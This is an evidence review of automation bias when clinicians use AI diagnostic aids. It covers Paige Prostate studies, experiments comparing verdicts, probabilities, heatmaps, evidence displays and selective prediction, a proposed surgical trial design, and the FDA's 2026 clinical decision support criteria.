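The manufacturer tested the software on 728 slides from different patients. Of the 311 slides with cancer, it missed nine and flagged 302, but it marked the wrong place on eight of the flagged slides. It also flagged 25 of the 417 benign slides because of blurred scans, pen marks and other artefacts. A pathologist who sees the software's marker on a pen mark can dismiss the alarm at once, which would be harder if the software gave only a verdict.

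The manufacturer also scanned 36 benign slides on three scanners. The software cleared 30 of them every time. The other six each received at least one false alarm but, by the FDA's totals, none received three, so the verdict on all six depended on the scanner. At least three benign slides also changed verdict when the same operator rescanned them on the same scanner. A pathologist normally sees one verdict from one scan and cannot tell that another scan might reverse it. Showing the score might have revealed some of these cases, if they were close to the threshold.

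### How pathologists changed their diagnoses

In the study behind the authorization, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer. They read each slide first without the software and then immediately again with its output. They could answer "cancer" or "no cancer", or defer the decision to ask for more stains, more tissue slices or a second opinion.

With deferrals counted as positive results, average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%. Specificity rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, which could be due to chance. Two general pathologists who had found only about three-quarters of the cancers on their own gained 24 and 19 percentage points in sensitivity, while the other 14 gained about 5 on average.

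Pathologists changed about four-fifths of the missed cancers they corrected from "no cancer" to "deferred", and only a fifth straight to "cancer". The software therefore helped mainly by prompting further tests. A surgeon can sometimes do the same by asking for a frozen section, but has much less time. The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%", because pathologists normally order extra tests when in doubt and many patients have cancer in several cores.

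*Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 610 slides. They come from the same experiment as the FDA analysis, which left out 83 of the slides because they came from patients already represented. Of the 18 pathologists mentioned in the abstract, 16 completed the work. Together they made 9,760 pairs of readings and changed their answer in 797.

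| Change after seeing the software's output | Pairs of readings |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right or deferred | 341 |
| Deferred to right | 288 |
| Right to deferred | 114 |
| Right or deferred to wrong | 54 |

The pathologists read every slide twice, so some corrections could have come from the second look. Raciti and colleagues point out that the software's verdict was right in all 341 cases in the first row. But it was right on 583 of the 610 slides overall, so most corrections would have matched its verdict even if the pathologists had ignored it. If the second look alone explained the corrections, about 15 of them should have fallen on slides the software misjudged, and none did. The software probably helped, but without a group that read the slides twice unaided, nobody can tell how much.

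### When the software was wrong

Pathologists changed to a wrong answer in only 0.6% of all readings, but most readings involved slides that the software judged correctly. Its effect when it was wrong is more relevant to overreliance. It misjudged 27 slides (five missed cancers and 22 benign slides wrongly flagged), which account for 432 readings across the 16 pathologists.

The article is inconsistent about how many of the 54 harmful changes the software caused. According to the text, it caused 46 (85%), but a caption implies only about eight. The larger number fits the details better. In 15 readings, a pathologist changed a correct "no cancer" to "cancer", and in 12 of those the software had wrongly flagged the slide. According to the text, the software also caused 112 of the 114 changes from a correct diagnosis to a deferred one.

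If those counts are right, pathologists switched to a wrong answer in about 11% of the readings of slides the software misjudged, and went from a correct answer to deferring in another 26%. Seven pathologists had correctly ruled out cancer on one benign slide that the software wrongly flagged, but after seeing the output, six deferred and one diagnosed cancer. Deferring is much safer than accepting the verdict, though it takes time and requires extra tests. The reported results of the gallbladder experiment include no comparable middle option for the surgeons who judged wrong overlays.

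The study provides much less evidence about false reassurance. The software missed only five cancers, and four of those were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a label for small areas that look suspicious but not clearly cancerous. Readers also saw the output only after finishing their own search, as in the Claire trial. In four readings, a pathologist changed a correct "cancer" to "no cancer" even though the software had flagged the slide. Raciti and colleagues think these were probably data-entry mistakes, but on one of the slides the software had marked the wrong spot.

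### What a single point can hide

A marked point is most useful when the cancer is small. On one slide, an aggressive cancer took up 2% of the tissue. Twelve pathologists called the slide benign and one deferred. After seeing the marked point, nine of these 13 diagnosed cancer and the other four deferred. With only a verdict, they would have had to search the whole slide again.

But a single point can mislead when a slide has several abnormal areas. Suppose the software gives its highest score to a harmless cluster of glands and a slightly lower one to a real tumour elsewhere. The "suspicious" result is correct, but a pathologist who sees that the marked glands are benign may dismiss it. The display doesn't show whether any other area scored above the threshold. In the manufacturer's test, the FDA counted a flagged cancer as missed if the point was in the wrong place, which lowered the software's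 sensitivity from 97.1% to 94.5%.

The point also marks the area most likely to be cancer, which is not necessarily the most dangerous. According to the FDA's summary, the point has no connection with the Gleason score, which pathologists use to grade how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. On a slide with two tumours, the software could mark the more typical one and leave a more aggressive one unmarked. The study measured only whether pathologists detected cancer on each slide, so it can't show whether the point made them overlook a second area. Such an oversight could matter more for a surgeon, since tumour at two places on a specimen may require two cuts.

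### Results from three hospitals

In 2021, the UK's health guidance body, NICE, rated the evidence for Paige Prostate as low to moderate and asked for studies of UK patients, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. The ARTICULATE PRO study has since tested the software in routine work at three English hospitals. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) states that specialist pathologists used AI to report 1,049 of the 1,613 patients' biopsies. The hospitals used an expanded version of the software that also graded tumours and coloured the areas by grade.

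For 386 biopsies at two of the hospitals, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's output. If the diagnosis and the output disagreed in ways the protocol specified, the pathologist ordered extra stains or asked a colleague. This happened with 142 biopsies. Pathologists changed 21 reports (5.4% of the 386), and local panels judged that five of the changes (1.3%) could have affected treatment.

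The binary verdict accounted for only two of the 21 changes, one from benign to cancer and one from benign to ASAP. The other 19 were changes of grade. In the published list of cases, the final grade matched the AI's in nine of those 19. In the other ten, it differed from both the AI's grade and the pathologist's first one, so the benefit came from the review rather than from the AI's answer.

The one new cancer diagnosis also shows how hard it is to measure what people would do without AI. The pathologist had noticed the tiny suspicious area and considered ordering a stain, but recorded the biopsy as benign, expecting the AI to flag the area if it needed staining. The AI flagged it, so the case counts as a cancer that AI caught, but the pathologist might have ordered the stain if no AI check had been coming. An "unaided" first reading may be less careful when the reader knows that AI help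 will follow.

Pathologists at all three hospitals then handled another 604 biopsies with the AI available from the start. The share of biopsies needing extra stains fell from 39% before AI to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. Reports arrived about 30 hours sooner at one hospital, with no statistically significant change at the others.

Fewer stains are a benefit only if pathologists are not missing cancers as a result. The share of biopsies diagnosed as cancer did not fall at any of the hospitals, which is evidence against a large increase in missed cancers. But Browning and colleagues had no independent expert diagnosis to compare with. They measured the AI's accuracy against the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing the AI's output. If the AI missed a cancer and the pathologist then missed it too, the AI's negative result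 would count as correct.

When pathologists diagnosed first, 11 of the AI's 54 negative verdicts (20%) were wrong. Nine of these cases were ASAP and two were cancer. When pathologists could see the AI's verdict from the start, only six of 120 (5%) counted as wrong, all of them ASAP. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists diagnose ASAP inconsistently and may have been unusually cautious when they had to diagnose first. Another possibility is that seeing "not suspicious" early made pathologists less inclined to report a doubtful area. The study can't separate these explanations.

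Pathologists nevertheless valued the negative result most. In a survey at the end of the study, all eight respondents were confident that a biopsy with nothing flagged would prove benign in most cases. Browning and colleagues warn that overreliance could let cancers go undetected, and recommend that pathologists keep examining all the tissue on every slide. That advice is hard to reconcile with the time savings if pathologists save much of that time by looking less closely at slides the AI has cleared.

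At least two of the three hospitals have adopted the software for routine use. The medical AI company Tempus bought the software's developer, Paige, in 2025, according to LabMedica's *Tempus AI Acquires Digital Pathology Company Paige* (2025). The software is certified under the European Union's current rules for diagnostic tests, according to Tempus' *The landmark journey of Paige Prostate*.

### Bad advice in the form of a number

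Pathologists can also follow wrong advice when it comes as a number. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too little tumour. The experts judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged the same images with a real AI system's estimate beside them. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

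Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common method of DNA sequencing needs at least that much tumour. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (about 7%) went from right to wrong after wrong advice and 29 went from wrong to right after correct advice, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. When the experts had unlimited time, their average error still fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. AI advice can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while moving some to the wrong side of a threshold used to decide the next step.

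The 7% figure is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate among experts who were right and then saw wrong advice must be higher. However, no group judged the images twice without AI, and people rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, especially on images close to 25%. Still, the final estimates in the 38 cases were off by an average of 24 points, so many were not near misses.

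For half the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. They made 19 right-to-wrong changes both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with it and 19 without. With so few cases and such varied errors, that increase could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that the experts moved closer to the AI's estimate under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 across all the images. A countdown only roughly imitates the pressure of surgery, where a delay can harm the patient.

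### Holding on to a first judgement

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville and the rest of the team analysed the same data again to find out how the experts combined the AI's estimate with their own. They fitted a weighted average:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and the AI suggests 40%. The formula gives a final estimate of about 29%. If the true value is 20%, the expert has moved only partway towards the AI but has still crossed the 25% threshold and changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

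The team calls this pull towards the AI's number "anchoring", which means giving too much weight to information because it came first. But the experts' own first estimates had slightly more influence than the AI's estimates did. The team also reports that experts seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether the advice was right or wrong. The experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 estimates.

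The experts were not necessarily being stubborn. After two weeks, they may have forgotten their first estimates and judged the same image in the same way. Averaging is also sensible if the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The difficulty is knowing when to give the AI's estimate less weight. The experts gave it a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own estimate, and 0.74 when it was closer. They seem to have recognised some of the bad advice without fully discounting it. Part of the difference may be statistical, because someone whose first estimate was far off would tend to come closer to the truth on a second attempt even without help.

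Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less. The predicted difference in reliance between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15 is about 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale, though the first group had only two people. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI tended to follow it more closely, so a surgeon's confidence after seeing a device's reading may be poor evidence that the surgeon has checked it.

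The system in this experiment gave its advice as a percentage and also showed which cells it had detected and some example images, so here too automation bias occurred without a binary format. But like the BI-RADS categories in the Dratsch experiment, the percentage did not show how sure the system was. No participant saw only "above 25%" or "below 25%", so the experiment can't show whether a binary verdict would have misled the experts more often.

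## Whether scores, heatmaps, evidence or silence work better

A display improves on a binary output alone if it helps people follow correct advice or recover from wrong advice. Researchers need to measure both, because anything that only lowers trust in the AI will help when the AI is wrong and hurt when it is right.

Experiments measure recovery in two ways. In some, people see the advice from the start, and researchers count how often they reach the right answer when the AI is wrong. In others, people answer before they see the advice, and researchers count how many of those who began with the right answer kept it after seeing wrong advice. The second method gives better evidence about overreliance, but it tends to give higher recovery rates, because it leaves out people who could not have solved the case alone.

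### Heatmaps

A heatmap could reveal a wrong diagnosis by showing that the model relied on the wrong part of an image. Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested heatmaps in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which 94 radiographers and student radiographers looked for abnormalities on X-rays of the upper limb. Participants judged each image first without a heatmap and then with one. After the last image of an examination, they saw the AI's binary diagnosis and its percentage confidence, and could change their answer again. The table shows their accuracy at each step.

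| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was correct, the heatmap made no difference, but accuracy rose by 13 percentage points after the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell slightly at each step, though these falls could be due to chance.

Every participant in Rainey and colleagues' experiment saw all the heatmaps before the diagnosis, so the improvement after the diagnosis does not establish that a verdict with a confidence level works better than a heatmap. By then, participants had also looked at every view of the limb. The extra views could explain some of the improvement, and so could the combination of heatmap and diagnosis. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed one group that saw only heatmaps and another that saw only diagnoses.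 The diagnosis also came with a percentage, so the experiment did not test a bare verdict.

The AI's poor performance makes the results even harder to interpret. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it would have scored the same by calling them all normal, since nine showed an abnormality. Heatmaps from such a weak model may confuse people in ways that a better model's would not. The confidence figure could also mislead, because the AI missed one abnormality with 99.3% confidence. Participants working alone did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so the two rows of the table cover cases of different difficulty. Each participant saw only three examinations, and 40 of the 94 used a phone.

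Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw its explanation.

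The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a small benefit. But a display that raises confidence without raising accuracy would be a poor safeguard during surgery. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models on clinical second opinions, describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

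### Probabilities and written explanations

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave each format to a separate group, so the order of formats could not affect the results. They asked 100 students to solve ten difficult visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a heatmap, a written explanation or the probability of each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the groups with AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups with AI.

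In a third experiment, 80 students answered verbal logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, again with an AI that was right on six out of ten. The table shows both measures for the main formats.

| Task and display | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Visual puzzles, with a language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
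| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions, with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic questions, with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the visual puzzles, students recovered from wrong answers more than twice as often with probabilities as with written explanations. However, each group had only 20 students, and the differences in recovery between formats narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups also used different AIs, with a language model supplying the answers that came with written explanations and a network designed for these puzzles supplying those that came with probabilities. One system's mistakes may have been more tempting than the other's.

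On the logic questions, the language model's explanations did best on both measures. They raised accuracy to 72.5%, and only the group that saw them did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem, whereas in a visual puzzle people must translate the words back into shapes. Probabilities were less useful for the logic questions because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

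Judging tissue by eye seems more like the visual puzzles, so a probability might help surgeons more than a paragraph of reasoning. This is a guess based on students solving puzzles, and even with the best display the students failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers.

The probabilities also contained information the students did not use. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the responses of the group that had seen them, taking the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and keeping the student's otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. All of the gain came from following more of the AI's correct answers (95.0%), while recovery fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. A surgical tool that used such a rule could improve average results but leave more of its errors uncorrected.

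### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to stop recommending an answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller argues that most decision support resembles Bluster, and that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option and look for reasons to accept it. Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the judgement to the person.

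A margin device built this way might show, instead of "positive", that two readings resemble tumour but came from tissue the surgeon's instruments had burnt. The surgeon would then have to decide whether tumour or burning was the more likely explanation. Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. Deciding whether to extend a margin fits that description better than deciding how to stop a bleed. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, so the idea can work with medical images.

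Experiments on whether it improves decisions have given mixed results. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 members of the public to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Participants worked alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. The table shows the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

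| Support | Average error | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, but the groups with evidence were significantly slower. In the evaluative group, only 63% of participants opened all the evidence for all four people. The AI was also only slightly better than people working alone, so no format could have helped much. Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues in which the same approach improved decisions about house prices without slowing people down. That experiment displayed some evidence automatically, which may have encouraged people to use it.

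The extra time might be acceptable in surgery. Ten more seconds for each of a specimen's six faces would add one minute, far less than a frozen section takes. The extra mental effort may matter more. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI requires more thought and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

### Whether people check the evidence

A system can also give a recommendation and let people inspect the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight verdicts from an AI fact-checker, four of which were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two source documents and then either use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

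This gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.0, roughly twice the surgeons' 0.47 with the gallbladder overlays. The tasks are too different to attribute the gap to the evidence, and the fact-checking experiment had no comparison group without access to the documents. Choosing more research was also easier than finding the right answer, and participants had up to five minutes per claim.

The experiment showed some participants reasons for the verdict, some reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and some only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. These differences had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. But 83% of participants without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Some people therefore seem to have relied on the explanation instead of reading all the evidence. A surgeon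 with a fluent summary on the screen might likewise spend less time examining the specimen.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested AI answers with cited evidence on 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with extracts from guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They judged whether each extract supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

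The benefit depended on whether the physicians thought the citations supported the answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to the AI's correct answer after starting wrong | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the AI | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Relying on citations made sense overall. When most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in about two-thirds of cases.

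The citations may not have caused this. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the extracts more generously, and Chanda and colleagues did not test a group that saw the answers without citations. Still, the result suggests that evidence protects people only if they can tell when it does not support the conclusion. Showing a surgeon an image of suspicious-looking tissue beside a false alarm could make the alarm harder to reject.

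### Instructions and descriptions

The wording of an output matters even when the output has only two values. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues showed 438 clinicians summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line and asked them whether to send medical help or contact the police for each call. Some saw an instruction from an AI system, such as a recommendation to call the police. Others saw a description, in which the system either flagged the call for risk of violence or displayed no flag. The researchers deliberately biased one version of the AI to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

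When the biased AI gave an instruction to call the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. When it only flagged a risk of violence, the odds ratio was 0.87, which is consistent with no effect. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, the instruction would raise that to about 55%, while the flag would leave it near 30%. Clinicians who saw the biased instructions were also more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, but those who worked alone or saw flags showed no such disparity.

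Descriptions also weakened the influence of the unbiased AI, from a ratio of 2.74 to 1.57. Adam and colleagues did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit of resisting bad advice outweighed the harm of following good advice less often. But it shows that two binary displays can produce very different levels of reliance. A margin device that displays "tumour signal detected" might leave surgeons freer to disagree than one that displays "remove more tissue", though nobody has compared the two in surgery. In the main MarginProbe trial, the device displayed only "positive", but the protocol instructed surgeons to cut in response.

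### Withholding doubtful predictions

If wrong advice does harm, a system could withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that people who receive no prediction perform as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

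The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant the condition was likely. Clinicians judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the scores or only the correct ones, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician in place of each wrong score. The table covers only conditions where the researchers had marked the AI's score as potentially harmful.

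| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points, which is further evidence that graded output can mislead people. Withholding those scores recovered five of the 12 points. It prevented nearly all of the unneeded treatments that the wrong scores had added, but none of the added missed treatments.

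Clinicians may have read the silence as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have classified the patient as having it. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that conditions with displayed scores came to mind more easily than those without. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, but by only two among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

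A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to hide. They withheld every wrong score and a few correct ones. A real system would have to use its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would still display errors made with high confidence, as when the AI in the X-ray experiment missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence.

A surgeon could mistake a blank result for a clean one, for example when a gallbladder overlay hides everything below 90% confidence. An explicit message that the system has withheld a result may not be enough, since the clinicians in Jabbour's study saw such a message and still missed treatments. It might work better to also suggest a next step, such as a frozen section, but that would need testing.

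### Judging before seeing the advice

A hospital could keep the same display but have surgeons commit to a judgement before seeing it. They would then have to examine the tissue for themselves, and any later disagreement with the device would prompt a second look. Psychologists call such methods "cognitive forcing". Miller describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing methods, including this one, slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall performance. Participants also liked them least.

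Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's can make people too reluctant to change their minds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then showed them an AI's rating on the same scale and let them adjust their own. The AI was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

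When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists kept a correct initial answer 85.6% of the time, but when the AI was right, they corrected a wrong initial answer only 10.0% of the time. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while following the AI every time would have given 79%. The scoring may have made them look more stubborn than they were, because it counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong. Someone who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had responded to the advice but was still marked wrong.

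The physicians in the citation experiment also answered first but behaved quite differently, adopting correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisting wrong advice 64.6% of the time. Answering first therefore does not produce a fixed level of reliance, which also depends on the task, the AI's record, how it presents its answer and people's confidence in their first answer. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students adopted a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Relying on confidence in this way helps only if people are more confident when they are right.

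None of these experiments compared the same people, or matched groups, with and without a first judgement, so they can't show the effect of committing to one first. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which using AI as either a first or a second opinion led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did. But better average performance doesn't show which arrangement led people to accept more wrong advice.

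In the most realistic test, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation. When asked whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically, they said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

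That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, well above the result for the gallbladder overlays. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors had no time limit. Eye-tracking, which worked for 19 of them, showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations more than safe ones, but did not look more at the AI's explanations or return to the patient's chart. They seem to have recognised bad doses by comparing them with what they already thought reasonable. This supports forming a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and suggests that the explanations did little to help them catch the errors.

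Judging first takes longer, because the person has to complete an assessment before the AI can help and may then have to reconsider it. It also loses much of the time AI saves by letting people skip part of the search. With a margin device, judging first could add little time, since surgeons already inspect the specimen and would only have to state which walls they intended to cut. With an overlay that changes throughout an operation, a surgeon would have to keep stopping to make a fresh judgement, which would be impractical during a bleed.

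### A decisive trial on surgeons

To test whether the binary format causes overreliance, a trial would show one group of surgeons "positive" or "negative" and another group the calibrated probability behind that result, with the threshold marked. Both groups would judge the same cases, with the same AI errors and the same neutral wording. A third group would review the cases a second time without AI, to measure how many answers change anyway. Further groups could see the location of the suspicious tissue, evidence for and against tumour, or a notice that the device had withheld its result.

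Half of each group would record an initial decision before seeing the output, so that the researchers could count the correct decisions that wrong advice overturned. The other half would see the output immediately, because recording a decision might itself reduce overreliance. Comparing the two halves would measure how much deciding first helps and how much time it adds.

The cases would need a reference diagnosis that did not depend on the AI. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows why. Measured overreliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when 23 ambiguous images were excluded. With an independent panel's diagnoses as the reference, every remaining instance was a person accepting the AI's failure to detect disease. The AI had raised no false alarms on those images, so the experiment could not test whether people would follow one. A surgical trial should include enough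 false alarms and missed tumours to report each separately.

The trial would also have to be larger than the gallbladder experiment, which had 19 surgeons. Suppose surgeons follow 60% of wrong verdicts, about the rate in that experiment, and showing a probability would cut this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 170 independent decisions about wrong advice in each group. But decisions by the same surgeon tend to be alike. If each surgeon judged ten wrong outputs and those decisions had a correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 33 surgeons. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, each surgeon would have to judge 100 cases to see ten wrong outputs, so researchers may have to use an AI that is wrong unrealistically often. They could then repeat the main comparison with fewer cases in a simulated operating room with a time limit.

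If surgeons followed wrong verdicts more often than wrong probabilities, but followed correct advice equally often in both formats, the verdict format would be the likely cause of the overreliance. The researchers would still have to check whether the verdicts made surgeons less critical or merely left out information they needed. They could calculate what an ideal decision maker would have done with each display and compare the surgeons' choices with that.

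## How the FDA treats single verdicts, and who is liable

Manufacturers don't have to run a trial like that before selling a surgical AI tool in the United States. The evidence they must provide depends first on whether the law treats their software as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies that exclusion.

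### The four criteria

Decision-support software is excluded from device regulation only if it meets all four criteria in the table. The right-hand column shows how each criterion, as the FDA (2026) interprets it, applies to a tool that analyzes tissue images during surgery.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Tool that reads tissue images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors | Fails |
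| 2. Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Fails, because its input is an image |
| 3. Recommendations | Support a clinician's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis |
| 4. Independent review | Let the clinician review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on it | Fails if the decision is urgent |

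Software is a device if it fails any one criterion, and this tool fails the data criterion because it analyses images. The FDA counts pathology images as medical images and counts identifying normal or abnormal structures as analysis, so software that labels anatomy during a gallbladder operation also fails the criterion. Software that analyses electrical signals, such as MarginProbe's, fails it too. The FDA reviewed MarginProbe, Claire and Paige Prostate as devices.

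A margin tool that showed a calibrated probability would be a device, just like one that showed "positive". The FDA's examples of devices include both a program that uses an image to decide whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign and one that uses an image to produce a prioritised list of possible diagnoses.

The format matters more for software that uses another system's results. The FDA treats a written finding, such as a BI-RADS category in a radiology report, as medical information and not as an image. Suppose a second program combines the word "positive" from a margin device's report with the patient's age and treatment history, then suggests options. Because it analyses no image, it could pass the data criterion even though it relies on a device that would fail it. It also would not have the score behind the verdict. If surgeons used the program during the operation, the urgency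 would probably still make it a device, but a version for planning treatment the following week might be exempt.

### One recommendation or several

The FDA came closest to regulating single verdicts directly in 2022, when it issued guidance that, according to the law firm Covington, required exempt software to offer a list of options. The requirement was hard to apply when only one option made medical sense, because a developer might have had to add others that no clinician should choose.

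On 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed this position. A specific diagnosis or directive still fails the recommendations criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

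Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, although Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, says it can now fall outside the device definition. The FDA has said only that it will not enforce the rules. Covington points out that the agency kept its interpretation of the law, so it could withdraw this leniency without Congress acting. The policy applies only when a single option is appropriate, but the FDA did not explain how a developer should establish that. A margin tool might not qualify even if it analysed no images, because a surgeon could respond to a positive reading by cutting, asking for a frozen section or leaving the tissue.

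The FDA replaced the guidance again on 29 January to make what it called a minor correction to two pages. The correction deleted references to time-critical decisions that did not match the 6 January revision.

### Automation bias is still in the guidance

In the 6 January revision, the FDA moved its discussion of urgent decisions and automation bias from the recommendations criterion to independent review. Some lawyers described the move as a deletion. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) says that the agency removed both topics and so allowed more software to avoid device status.

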